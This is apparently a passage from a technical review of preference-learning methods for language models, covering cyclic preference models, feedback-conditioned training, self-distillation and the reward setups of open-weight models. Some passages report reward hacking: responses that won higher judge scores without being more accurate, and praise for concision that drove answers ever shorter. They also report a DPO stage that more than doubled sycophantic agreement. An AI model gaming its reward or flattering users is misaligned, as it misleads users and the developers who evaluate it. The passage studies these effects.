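The weights $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_k$ can depend on the prompt, so accuracy, for example, could count for more for a medical question than for a poem request. With enough subspaces, GPM can represent any consistent set of pairwise probabilities for a fixed list of responses.

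Developers produce the vectors by adding a small output layer to a language model, much as they do for a scalar reward. The model processes the prompt with one response and outputs that response's vector. Comparing two vectors takes only a few multiplications, so GPM needs one pass through the network per response, whereas a pairwise model needs at least one per pair.

### Separating a ranking from a cycle

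Real preferences probably contain both a ranking and some cycles. Most people prefer a correct answer to a wrong one, but their preferences among several correct answers in different styles might be cyclic. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, represent the two parts separately. Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic (HRC) model adds a scalar reward to GPM:

$$s(y_i \succ y_j) = \big(r(y_i) - r(y_j)\big) + s_{\mathrm{GPM}}(y_i \succ y_j).$$

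The underlying theorem is that any antisymmetric set of scores splits in exactly one way into a transitive part and a cyclic part that averages to zero for each response. The transitive part comes from each response's average score against all responses, including a score of zero against itself.

In the three-group example, the log-odds are 0.62 for A over B, 1.10 for B over C, and 0.41 for C over A. Each response's average log-odds, counting 0 against itself, is 0.07 for A, 0.16 for B and −0.23 for C. Subtracting the differences between these averages from the log-odds leaves 0.71 for all three pairs. The group's preferences therefore combine a weak ranking of B, A, C with an even cycle, which on its own would have A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A 67% of the time each.

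HRC with one subspace can fit this exactly, but GPM with one subspace cannot if its vectors must have length 1, as is usual. In that case, no log-odds in a three-way cycle can exceed the sum of the other two, but here 1.10 exceeds 0.62 + 0.41. A second subspace removes this limit.

Huang and colleagues prove that one subspace can't represent both a cycle and a response that beats every member of it. That response would need all the others within the half-circle ahead of it, but the members of a cycle have to surround the centre. Two subspaces are enough, with one for the cycle and one for the dominant response. They also claim that for any fixed number of subspaces, there is some cycle to which no dominant response can be added. However, their proof fixes the cycle's vectors in advance, while their own two-subspace construction represents the same cycle with different vectors. A separate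 reward therefore helps more by making rankings easy to learn than by expressing rankings that GPM can't.

They tested this on synthetic data built from responses with ratings for several qualities. Three responses formed a cycle, each beating the next on a different quality, and a fourth beat all three. Models first learned that the fourth response was dominant, which brought accuracy to about 75%, and then learned the cycle, except for GPM with one subspace, which failed to learn it. HRC completed the first stage sooner than GPM with two subspaces and reached higher final accuracy.

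### Whether the accuracy gains come from cycles

Zhang and colleagues report that GPM predicted constructed cycles almost perfectly, while a Bradley-Terry model did no better than guessing. They also report that GPM consistently beat Bradley-Terry on RewardBench, a general test of reward models. The first result confirms the mathematics, but the ability to represent cycles cannot by itself explain the RewardBench result.

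Huang and colleagues trained all three kinds of model on the same data and tested them on RewardBench 2, where a model must pick the best of four responses. The table gives average accuracy.

| Preference model | Gemma-2B-it | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 55.93% | 70.10% |
| GPM, one subspace | 55.32% | 70.08% |
| GPM, two subspaces | 56.40% | 69.69% |
| HRC, one subspace | 57.63% | 70.95% |
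| HRC, two subspaces | 57.12% | 70.67% |

With the larger model, GPM did no better than Bradley-Terry, and HRC led by less than one point. Removing the fixed vector length from HRC raised the two-subspace result from 70.67% to 71.25%, so design choices unrelated to cycles can affect results about as much as HRC's lead. Huang and colleagues highlight the Ties category, where several answers are equally valid. With the larger model, HRC scored 74.51% in this category and Bradley-Terry scored 73.53%. These percentages match 76 and 75 correct out of 102, a difference of one item.

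A benchmark that labels one response as best and the others as worse contains no cycles, so a scalar model could in principle get every item right. Any gain from GPM on such a benchmark must therefore come from what it learned during training. Cycles in the training data might distort a scalar model's rewards more than GPM's scores, although the data contain no direct cycles if each prompt has only one pair of responses. GPM might also do better because it can fit preferences that have a clear order but whose log-odds don't add up as Bradley-Terry requires. Or its extra outputs and the limits on the size of its scores might make the network easier to train.

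HRC's cyclic part can include ranking as well as cycles. It contains no ranking only if the vectors average to zero, and in one trained model the average was about (0.13, −0.51), a large deviation for vectors of length 1. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the cyclic part may have captured some of the ranking.

Their training experiments also suggest that the ranking matters more than the cycles. They modified SPPO so that the scalar part counts for more in early rounds. In the main setting, the scalar and cyclic parts have weights of 2 and 0 in the first round, and 1.58 and 0.42 in the third and final round. This gave a length-controlled win rate of 41.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 40.6% for equal weights throughout and 38.7% for the reverse schedule. The differences are modest, but in the best of these runs the cyclic part always had less than a third of the scalar part's weight.

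A more direct test would be to collect every pairwise comparison among several responses to each prompt, from enough people to distinguish a cycle from noise. Researchers could then check whether GPM's advantage comes mostly from prompts with cycles, and compare GPM with a scalar model given similar extra capacity.

### General Preference Reinforcement Learning

Umer and colleagues use GPM for a different purpose. Their method, General Preference Reinforcement Learning (GPRL, May 2026), treats GPM's subspaces as separate dimensions of quality and tries to stop the policy from exploiting just one of them. It trains the policy with GRPO's clipped objective and KL penalty, but calculates the advantages differently:

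1. The policy writes eight responses to a prompt, and a fixed GPM gives each a vector.
2. In each subspace, every response gets its average score against the other seven.
3. GPRL divides these averages by their standard deviation within that subspace.
4. It adds the results across subspaces, using GPM's weights, to get one advantage per response.

A smaller example has four responses and three subspaces. In the first subspace, which happens to track length, the responses average 0.6, 0.2, −0.2 and −0.6. In each of the other two, they average −0.06, −0.02, 0.02 and 0.06. Adding the raw scores gives the first response 0.48, the highest total. Normalising each subspace separately and weighting them equally gives it 1.34 − 1.34 − 1.34 = −1.34, the lowest. The policy no longer gains by improving on one dimension and getting slightly worse on the others.

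However, normalisation also gives a difference of 0.06, which may be noise, as much influence as a difference of 0.6. Umer and colleagues acknowledge that the method will amplify any biases in GPM. GPRL changes how the dimensions are combined, but still reduces them to one advantage value per response.

The drift monitor checks whether one dimension is dominating the scores. It calculates each subspace's share of the total variance in scores and uses KL divergence to measure how far these shares have moved from their starting values. If three equal shares become 60%, 20% and 20%, the drift is 0.15, and if they become 80%, 10% and 10%, it is 0.46. When the drift exceeds 0.2, a controller reduces the weight of the dimension that has grown, increases the others, and raises the KL penalty by half at each adjustment, up to a limit. The controller gradually reverses these changes when the drift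 falls.

### Representation and optimiser

Umer and colleagues started every run from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used GPT-4 Turbo as both judge and opponent on AlpacaEval 2.0. The table shows their results with eight-billion-parameter preference models, along with results for two methods that use no separate reward model. GPO is an iterative method that Zhang and colleagues designed for GPM. It resembles SPPO but fits the policy to log-odds instead of win rates.

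| Method | Preference model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | None | 40.30% | 37.90% |
| SimPO | None | 44.70% | 40.50% |
| SPPO | Bradley-Terry | 42.55% | 40.92% |
| SPPO | GPM | 39.45% | 41.64% |
| GPO | Bradley-Terry | 40.37% | 38.56% |
| GPO | GPM | 38.98% | 41.54% |
| GRPO | Bradley-Terry | 41.92% | 40.51% |
| GPRL | GPM | 56.51% | 48.33% |

Neither change helped by itself. For both SPPO and GPO, replacing Bradley-Terry with GPM raised the raw win rate because the answers became longer, but it lowered the length-controlled win rate. Replacing SPPO with GRPO while keeping Bradley-Terry made almost no difference. Only GPRL, which combines GPM with a new way of calculating advantages, did much better, and its answers were about 15% shorter than GRPO's.

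Runs with different numbers of subspaces help to show where the gain came from. GPRL scored 44.2% with one subspace, 51.9% with two and 56.5% with three, and adding more gave no further improvement. Umer and colleagues describe the one-subspace version as equivalent to a Bradley-Terry-style reward, but their vectors have length 1, so one subspace can already represent a simple cycle with three vectors 120 degrees apart. The ability to represent such a cycle therefore added at most about two points over GRPO.

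The version with three subspaces but one shared normalisation scored 52.3%. Because the main runs set GPM's weights equal, this version is essentially GRPO on GPM's total score, apart from the size of the updates and the drift controller. Separate normalisation thus accounts for about four points of the 14.6-point gap between GPRL and GRPO with Bradley-Terry. The rest seems to come from comparing responses in several subspaces, and possibly from the controller.

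The controller's contribution is harder to assess. Without it, the score fell from 55.9% after the second epoch to 52.8% after the third. Stopping after the second epoch would have given a result less than one point below the controlled run's best of 56.8%. The reported drift is also puzzling, because in the uncontrolled run it was 0.11 at the end of the third epoch, well below the controller's threshold of 0.2. Unless the drift had briefly been higher, the controller would never have acted, and the difference between the two runs must have another cause.

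Timing also affects the main comparison, because GRPO with Bradley-Terry reached its best score before the third epoch and then declined. The 41.92% in the table therefore understates what early stopping would have achieved. Elsewhere, Umer and colleagues report 43.18% for this baseline without explaining the difference. They also ran the baseline themselves, and a team developing a new method usually tunes it more carefully than the methods it is compared against. These issues are still unlikely to account for the whole gap.

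The conclusion is also limited because Llama-3-8B-Instruct dates from 2024 and the results come from a single automated judge. On MT-Bench, GPRL scored 8.33 and GRPO 7.69. On Arena-Hard v2, their win rates were 1.3% and 0.8%, or roughly six and four wins out of 500 queries. With the stronger Gemma-2-9B-it as the starting model, GPRL reached 74.3% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with a published 72.4% for SimPO trained on preference labels from a reward model. This two-point lead is much smaller than the 12-point lead on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, although the two Gemma runs used different reward models.

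## Learning from written feedback without turning it into a number

The methods described so far reduce a judgement to a number, which omits the reason for it. Suppose a user asks how to reset a router. One response gives the right steps, but only after 900 words on how routers work. Another says to hold down the reset button but doesn't mention that this erases the network's password. An annotator gives both 3 out of 10. If the other two responses in the group get 7, GRPO gives both weak responses an advantage of −1 and lowers the probability of every token in them, including the correct steps. Written comments would have distinguished the two, because the first needs to be shortened and the second needs a warning about the password.

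With reinforcement learning, the policy can learn to give a short, complete answer only after it happens to produce one that scores well. A written comment can describe such an answer before the policy has ever produced one.

*Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, analysed a dataset in which annotators compared pairs of responses and explained their choices. A single annotator's choice contained most of the information needed to predict the majority's preference. The explanation added only a little, though it did help predict how strongly the annotator preferred the response. This test favours comparisons because it measures how well feedback predicts which response people prefer, not how much it helps improve either response.

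### Fine-tuning on revised responses

The oldest of the main mechanisms has four steps:

1. The model responds to a prompt.
2. A person or another model comments on the response.
3. The model revises the response with the comment in view.
4. Developers fine-tune the model to produce the revision from the original prompt alone.

Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues developed this approach in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) and *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), using human-written comments on summaries. They first tested whether models could follow a comment by asking them to remove up to three specified offensive words from sentences that contained up to ten. Only the largest GPT-3 models, with 175 billion parameters, succeeded more than a negligible share of the time. Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) replaced human comments with critiques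 that a model wrote by following a list of principles.

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, combine revision with a reward. If $y_1$ is the revision and $b_0$ is the average reward of the first attempts, the update is

$$\big(R(x, y_1) - b_0\big)\, \nabla \log \pi(y_1 \mid x).$$

The policy in this formula is conditioned only on the original prompt, so it learns to give the revised answer without the critique. The choice of baseline matters because critiques can make almost every revision correct. If one of four first attempts is correct and all four revisions are, each revision gets an advantage of 0.75 when the baseline is the first attempts' average. Using the revisions' own average would make every advantage zero, and the policy would learn nothing from them.

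Their second method trains the model to predict the critique, in addition to ordinary reward training. The table compares both methods with GRPO, all starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The scores are for first attempts, made without a critique.

| Task | GRPO | Learning from revisions | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest Path (puzzles) | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
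| MATH500 (after training on the DAPO problems) | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| LitBench (stories, scored from 1 to 10) | 6.83 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

The gains were large on puzzles and small on mathematics. A 235-billion-parameter model wrote the critiques, so the 8-billion-parameter policy may have benefited from the larger model's knowledge. The content of the critiques mattered, because learning from revisions worked less well when the only feedback was whether the previous answer was correct. Showing critiques during training was not enough by itself, since a model trained with GRPO over two attempts, with a critique in between, reached only 35.2% on first attempts at Knights and Knaves.

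### Asking for the response that would earn praise

In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) train a model, without a revision step, to produce the response that received a given comment. They then put praise in the prompt so that the model generates a response that fits it. They call the trained model a feedback-conditional policy (FCP).

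Let $p(c \mid x, y)$ be the probability that a commenter writes $c$ about response $y$. The policy they aim for follows from Bayes' rule:

$$\pi(y \mid x, c) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, p(c \mid x, y)}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, p(c \mid x, y')}.$$

Suppose the reference policy gives a correct but rambling answer 60% of the time, a short but wrong one 30%, and a short, correct one 10%. A reviewer writes "correct and concise" about each of the first two answers 5% of the time and about the third 80% of the time. Multiplying each answer's probability by the probability that it gets this comment gives 0.03, 0.015 and 0.08. Dividing these by their sum shows that a policy conditioned on the comment gives the three answers 24%, 12% and 64% of the time.

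This is also the best policy for the standard RLHF objective when $\beta$ is 1 and the reward is $\log p(c \mid x, y)$. For any fixed praise, then, the theory still contains a scalar reward. Training never computes it, however, because commenters supply comments and not the probability of writing them. FCP instead maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, c)\big]$$

over recorded prompts, responses and comments. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning with the comment as part of the input. It can use criticism as well as praise, since a bad response is a correct example of what earns a bad comment. Luo and colleagues expect the model's knowledge of language to do the rest. A model that has seen "correct but long-winded" and "short but wrong" may be able to work out what "correct and short" asks for.

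Training has two stages. In the offline stage, Qwen2.5-7B generated eight responses to each prompt. Luo and colleagues dropped prompts where all eight were right or all eight were wrong, and kept one correct and one incorrect response for each of the others. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, commented on the responses they kept, and they trained the policy on these responses and comments.

In the online stage, the policy receives a prompt with a piece of praise from a pool and generates four responses. GPT-5-nano comments on each, and the policy trains on each response paired with its new comment instead of the original praise. If a response generated with the praise "clear and correct" gets the comment "incoherent", the policy learns to associate that response with "incoherent".

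The main baselines were rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), which trains only on correct responses, and GRPO with scores from GPT-5-nano. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks and three general reasoning benchmarks, with separate training data for each group.

| Method | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| RFT | 30.4% | 44.6% |
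| FCP, offline stage only | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| GRPO | 38.4% | 43.9% |
| RFT, then GRPO | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| FCP, both stages | 38.7% | 47.8% |

FCP matched the best scalar method in each column, but a 0.3-point lead is too small to show that it is better. Training settings made a bigger difference. With smaller batches of prompts and one update per batch instead of four, FCP averaged 35.3% on mathematics.

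There is clearer evidence that the policy learned what the comments meant. On MATH500, it scored 68.5% when prompted for a response that would earn full praise and 17.1% when prompted for one that would be called incoherent and incomplete. When the comment mentioned superfluous code, 74.3% of responses contained code. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hardly changed its behaviour when given the same comments.

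Luo and colleagues' claim that FCP works "without relying on verifiers, scalar conversion, or data filtering" is true of the loss function but not of the whole experiment. They used correctness to select the offline data and gave GPT-5-nano the reference answers. They also used its numerical scores to determine which comments went into the pool of praise.

FCP did not remove the risk of reward hacking. Luo and colleagues take it as a sign that FCP resists reward hacking that, late in training, GRPO's responses got higher scores from GPT-5-nano than FCP's without being more accurate. But when the feedback included praise for concision, FCP's responses kept getting shorter and training became unstable. Probably, short responses were praised as concise, and training on that praise made later ones even shorter. Luo and colleagues removed all praise related to length.

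### Distilling feedback into the policy

In self-distillation, one model acts as both student and teacher. The student answers the prompt. The teacher is the same model with the feedback added to its prompt, and it recalculates the probability of each token in the student's answer without writing a new one. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, call their version Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). The advantage of token $y_t$ given feedback $f$ is

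$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. If a token has a probability of 0.6 without the feedback and 0.06 with it, its advantage is about −2.3. A token that goes from 0.5 to 0.6 gets about 0.18. These are numbers, but they come from the model's own predictions, and nobody has to rate the response. They also give a signal when every response in a group fails, whereas GRPO gives none.

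In one example, the model writes a Python function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is "Don't include n". The teacher lowers the probability of the code that sets the end of the range and leaves the probability of most of the other code unchanged.

On competitive programming problems, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. The feedback was error messages and failed tests, not human comments. If another of the model's attempts was correct, the teacher received that solution too. In shorter runs, error messages alone gave 39.9%, a correct solution alone gave 42.6%, and both together gave 48.3%. Much of the gain therefore depended on having a program to check which attempts were correct. SDPO still did better than GRPO when Hübotter and colleagues averaged its token advantages into one number per response, as in GRPO, so feedback can help even when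 training reduces it to a number.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to real users' messages. It used 14,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of chatbot logs, and treated each follow-up message as feedback on the response before it. For example, if a user asks for a yes or no, gets "YES, water is wet", and complains, the teacher lowers the probability of the extra words.

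Qwen3-8B improved on every benchmark Kleine Buening and colleagues tested, and its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. Qwen3-4B's win rate rose from 37.9% to 46.1%, but its score on Arena-Hard's mathematics and coding prompts fell from 9.0% to 7.8%. The gains for two Olmo models were mostly around one point or less. The researchers also show that, under idealised assumptions, the method implicitly maximises a reward that the user never states, so its theory, like FCP's, still includes a scalar reward even though training doesn't use one.

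### Objections to training on comments

Comments can be vague or contradict each other. FCP doesn't need to act on a vague remark like "I'm not sure, maybe try again?", because the remark is only part of the input. When GPT-5-nano imitated casual users instead of professional reviewers, FCP's mathematics average fell from 35.3% to 32.8%, still above the starting model's 27.0%. Real users may be harder to learn from than simulated ones. Contradictions are more difficult. If some annotators praise detail and others complain about length, FCP can learn both patterns, but developers still have to choose which praise to ask for.

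Developers can also improve the critiques. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) trains a critic model with a reward based on how much its comments improve the revised responses. This gives the policy better comments, but the critic itself learns from a numerical reward.

Training on feedback can also change behavior that the feedback wasn't about. A user who writes "shorter, please" about a router may still want full detail about a medicine. *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports a similar problem within a single response, where a teacher model that is given feedback also passes on preferences unrelated to it. The paper's method treats the comment as evidence for or against each possible next token, to separate the comment's effect from the teacher's unrelated preferences.

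*The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) found that the form of the feedback affects this problem. When the teacher saw a reference solution to a mathematics problem, it lowered the probability of nearly every token in the student's answer, even when the answer was correct, because the reference used different wording. A critic that copied the student's correct steps word for word and rewrote only the wrong ones gave better results. When the feedback on a correct step was just "This step is correct", the teacher still lowered that step's probability. Ordinary human comments may therefore be poorly suited to this kind of training.

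On a 30-problem test, Kara and Ersoy's Qwen3-1.7B model averaged 35.8% with step-by-step critiques, 30.6% with reference solutions and 19.7% with GRPO. The critiques came from a 32-billion-parameter model that could see the reference solutions. The gap between critiques and reference solutions amounts to fewer than two problems. Kara and Ersoy also reported each method's best result across checkpoints.

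All three mechanisms also need a model that can understand the feedback. Much smaller models can use comments now than in 2022, but size still matters. SDPO's lead over GRPO grew with model size, and SDPO did worse than GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Adding GRPO's advantages to SDPO's helped the smallest Qwen3 model but slightly hurt the larger ones. Other researchers train the model to understand feedback better. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) argues that a fixed teacher stops being useful as the student improves, so it trains the teacher too. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) finds only modest gains from showing feedback to the teacher, and adds feedback prediction as a task.

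The last objection is that written feedback gives developers nothing to optimise beyond the comments they have. A reward model can score new responses, whereas a comment applies to only one. Once the teacher's predictions match the student's, self-distillation stops changing the model, even if the response is still poor. Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge that SDPO's advantages give a biased estimate of how to raise the expected reward.

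The usual remedy is to keep collecting comments, but this takes a great many. Each online step of FCP used 2,048 prompts with four responses each, so 30 steps needed about 246,000 comments. Among the experiments from 2025 and 2026 described above, only Kleine Buening and colleagues' study of chat logs trained on comments from real people, and it used a fixed set of old conversations. The others got their feedback from a model or a program, which acts much like a reward model and can pass on its own errors.

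### Turning comments into a reward

A middle course uses written feedback to build a reward. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, started from a dataset of about 40,000 prompts with two responses each, on which more than 7,000 people had written comments. They converted the comments into yes-or-no judgements in several steps:

1. A language model listed the principles each comment mentioned, such as clarity or accuracy, and whether the response met them. It had to quote the part of the comment that supported each judgement.
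2. The researchers removed judgements whose quotations did not match the comment, along with those marked "partially".
3. They kept a principle only if every other annotator of the response had mentioned something similar.

The strict filter reduced 1.2 million principles to about 100,000. In a small check, the majority of three volunteers agreed with the extracted judgement 88.9% of the time. The filter makes the data more reliable, but it discards any reason that only one annotator noticed.

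Wang and colleagues train a reward model to predict whether a response meets a stated principle. They report that models trained this way outperformed Bradley-Terry models trained on matched data. Developers can also choose the principle when they use the model, which they can't do with an ordinary reward model.

Other reward models write a critique before giving a score, and Constitutional AI uses written principles to generate preferences between responses. In both cases, the language helps produce the judgement, but the policy receives only the result. In the router example, the long answer would pass on completeness and fail on concision, and the short one would do the reverse. If developers give one point for each pass, a short, complete answer gets 2 and the two faulty ones get 1 each, so the policy again receives the same number for opposite faults.

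## Why reward scores still dominate in practice

Most training recipes still give the policy one number per response, but that number often no longer comes from a scalar reward model fitted to human comparisons. Technical reports on open-weight models from May 2025 to October 2026 show this shift.

### What open-weight developers use

Alibaba's Qwen3 stays closest to standard RLHF. According to *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), its general reinforcement-learning stage used three kinds of reward. Fixed rules checked features such as format. Where the developers supplied a reference answer, an older Qwen model scored the response against it. For a broader range of prompts, a reward model trained on human preferences gave each response a scalar score.

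DeepSeek no longer uses a scalar reward model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to check, and a generative reward model for the rest. A generative reward model is a language model that judges responses by writing text, usually with some reasoning before the verdict. In DeepSeek's version, the policy itself judges responses using written rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains it both to judge and to answer. Its verdicts still become rewards for GRPO, but these rewards train only the specialist models described earlier, and the final model learns from those specialists.

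NVIDIA's judges compare responses in pairs. The judge in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) compares each response with two others from the same group. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) compares all the pairs, and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compares every response with one fixed answer from Google's Gemma 4. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) describes a similar scheme for CompassMax-V3-Thinking, a model from the e-commerce company Shopee. When a reference answer is available, a response earns 1 if the judge rates it at least as good as the reference, and 0 otherwise.

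The Allen Institute for AI uses DPO instead. *Olmo 3* (2025) pairs responses that differ greatly in quality, on the theory that the difference matters more than how good either response is. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) lists the data as 125,000 pairs that match a response from a 32-billion-parameter model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT model, and 10,000 pairs from longer conversations. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) reuses an Olmo preference dataset.

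| Model | Preference signal | How it reaches the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Scalar reward model, or a judge with a reference answer | One score per response |
| DeepSeek-V4 | The policy judging responses with rubrics | One score per response |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Judge compares each response with two others | Average of the judge's scores |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | Judge compares all pairs | Scores combined across comparisons |
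| Nemotron 3.5 Super | Judge compares each response with one fixed answer | One score per response |
| CompassMax-V3-Thinking | Judge compares each response with a reference answer | 1 or 0 |
| Olmo 3 | Pairs from a strong and a weak model, or judged by a GPT model | DPO loss |
| Instella-MoE | Pairs from a strong and a weak model | DPO loss |

Six of the eight models learn from a number attached to each response, so reward scores dominate in this sample. At least five of the eight also learn from programmatic checkers. Only Qwen3's report describes a Bradley-Terry scalar reward model, so models of that kind do not dominate. The sample is small, and the models are not very independent because three come from NVIDIA and two share DPO data.

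Developers of closed models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, generally don't publish this much detail about their current systems. Outsiders can't tell whether these developers use scalar or pairwise preference signals, how much of the training each signal accounts for, or how often they collect new judgements, so any claim about what dominates across the industry is partly a guess.

### How close these recipes come to SPO

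NVIDIA's recipe for Nemotron 3 Nano, like SPO, has a judge compare responses from the same policy and turns the results into rewards, but it uses helpfulness scores instead of win rates. The judge, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model further trained on preference data, scores each of the two responses for helpfulness from 1 to 5. It also ranks the pair from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). Each response is in two comparisons, and its reward is the average of its helpfulness scores from them.

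The ranking matters only when the two scores are equal. If both responses get 4 and the ranking is 2, the first response's score rises by 1.5 to 5.5 and the second's falls to 2.5. Breaking a tie can therefore create a larger gap than a difference in scores, since these tied responses end up 3 apart while responses rated 4 and 3 end up only 1 apart. Because the ranking is used only for ties, a cyclic preference can affect the policy only through ties or if the judge rates a response differently depending on which response it is paired with.

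*Tournament-GRPO* (2026), a paper on long-form writing, uses a method closer to SPO, but only as one of its baselines. The judge compares all the responses to a prompt with one another, and each response's main reward is its share of wins. Apart from the scale, this is the same reward SPO uses for language models.

Olmo's DPO data has moved even further from the original idea of preference learning. No one judged the 125,000 pairs from the strong and weak models, because the recipe treats the larger model's response as the better one. DPO suits this kind of data because, as *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) points out, it doesn't depend on how the responses were generated, so developers can use text from other models. However, the same paper notes that a lower DPO loss doesn't guarantee a higher expected reward.

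Two reports describe side effects of DPO. In Olmo 3, the rate of sycophantic agreement, or going along with what the user says, more than doubled after the DPO stage and stayed high through the reinforcement learning that followed. Training on the strong-and-weak pairs alone produced more of it than training on the judged pairs alone. Instella-MoE was less accurate after its first DPO run than after supervised fine-tuning. The developers fixed this by switching off two mechanisms that spread work among the model's specialised subnetworks. They had configured both for higher learning rates.

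### The cost of comparisons

Comparing responses takes more judge calls than scoring them. Scoring a group of eight responses, the size that *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) uses, takes eight calls. Comparing all the pairs takes 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 calls, or 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders, according to the formulas in *MatrixReward* (2026). *ArenaRL* (2026) describes the number of calls as a central bottleneck in applying pairwise training to open-ended agent tasks.

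The number of pairs grows with the square of the group size. Nemotron 3 Nano sampled 16 responses to each of 128 prompts per training step, so comparing every pair would have taken 15,360 judge calls per step. NVIDIA instead arranged the responses in a circle and compared each with the next, which took 2,048 calls. Each response appears first in one comparison and second in the other, which partly offsets the judge's bias towards one position.

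Other researchers cut the number of comparisons in different ways. ArenaRL runs a knockout tournament and uses seeding to decide which responses to compare. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) splits the group into random pairs, judges each pair in both orders, and leaves tied responses out of the update.

| Scheme | Calls for 8 responses | Calls for 16 responses |
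|---|---|---|
| Score each response | 8 | 16 |
| All pairs, one order | 28 | 120 |
| All pairs, both orders | 56 | 240 |
| Circle | 8 | 16 |
| Random pairs, both orders | 8 | 16 |
| Knockout tournament | 7, plus any for seeding | 15, plus any for seeding |
| One fixed reference answer | 8 | 16 |

Schemes that make fewer comparisons lose information. When responses are arranged in a circle, each is compared only with its two neighbors. If only wins count, the third-best of 16 responses gets the lowest possible reward when it sits between the best two. NVIDIA's graded scores reduce this problem. With random pairs, each response is compared with only one other. In an unseeded tournament, the second-best response is eliminated in the first round if it is paired with the best.

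Using a fixed reference answer loses precision, and it also gives each response a fixed win rate, so the policy is maximising an ordinary scalar reward even if the judge's preferences are cyclic. The choice of reference can also determine which response the policy learns to give. In the three-group example, the policy will learn to give C if the reference is A, because C has the highest win rate against A (60%). Likewise, it will learn to give A if the reference is B (65%), and B if the reference is C (75%).

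Compute has clearly influenced developers, since NVIDIA gives it as the reason for the circle. But the schemes above reduce the number of calls to the number of responses, so the number of calls can no longer explain a preference for scalar models. The remaining difference is in the compute each call takes. A scalar model reads a response once and outputs a number, whereas a generative judge may write hundreds of words first. Comparing responses doesn't inherently require that extra text, since GPM, the embedding model described earlier, also needs only one pass per response.

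The judge may not need to write out its reasoning. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trained policies with four-billion-parameter judges and rated the results on an Elo scale. With judges trained for the task, the policy peaked at 961 when the judge answered directly and 803 when it reasoned first. With off-the-shelf judges, reasoning first gave the higher peak.

Human labels are another expense, and here generative judges have the advantage. DeepSeek cites the extensive annotation required by scalar reward models as a drawback and, in assessing its own system, says that its judge needed only a small, diverse set of human annotations.

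### Mixing and reusing rewards

A score is also easy to combine with other rewards in the same training run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes training with programmatic checkers as keeping the RLHF objective and replacing the reward model. The same code can therefore run both kinds of training. Nemotron 3.5 Super's developers run both together, sending each response to a checker or a reward model depending on the task.

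Numerical rewards are also easy to adjust. While training Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA found that responses could quickly grow longer, mostly in the reasoning, which the judge didn't see. NVIDIA added two terms to the reward, one that compares the length of each response's reasoning with the rest of its group and one that does the same for the answer. If the reasoning lengths are evenly spread, the shortest gains 0.25 and the longest loses 0.25, on a base scale of roughly 1 to 5. The shortest response also gets a bonus of 0.5 if its base reward is in the group's top fifth. Responses became 30% less verbose during training without losing accuracy.

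These conveniences favour numbers over text or DPO pairs, but they don't favour scalar reward models over comparisons, because a win rate is also a number. SPO passes a win rate to PPO, and NVIDIA adds length terms to the scores from a pairwise judge. DPO is harder to combine with checkers, which may be why Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 run it as a separate stage before reinforcement learning.

Absolute scores help developers choose prompts. Before training Nemotron 3 Nano with checkers, NVIDIA tested the supervised model on every task and removed the tasks it always solved. Training then moved from easier tasks to harder ones. Win rates within a group can't guide this choice, because they average 50% on every prompt, however hard it is.

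A Bradley-Terry model is not much better for filtering responses by a fixed threshold, because the level of its scores can vary between prompts. Checkers don't have this problem, and rubric-based judges may have less of it because their scale has a stated meaning.

Reward models can also pick the best of several responses to one prompt, where only the differences between scores matter. They save very little work over a pairwise judge here, since choosing the best of 25 responses takes either 25 scores or 24 comparisons in a knockout tournament.

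### Direct tests of scalar models against judges

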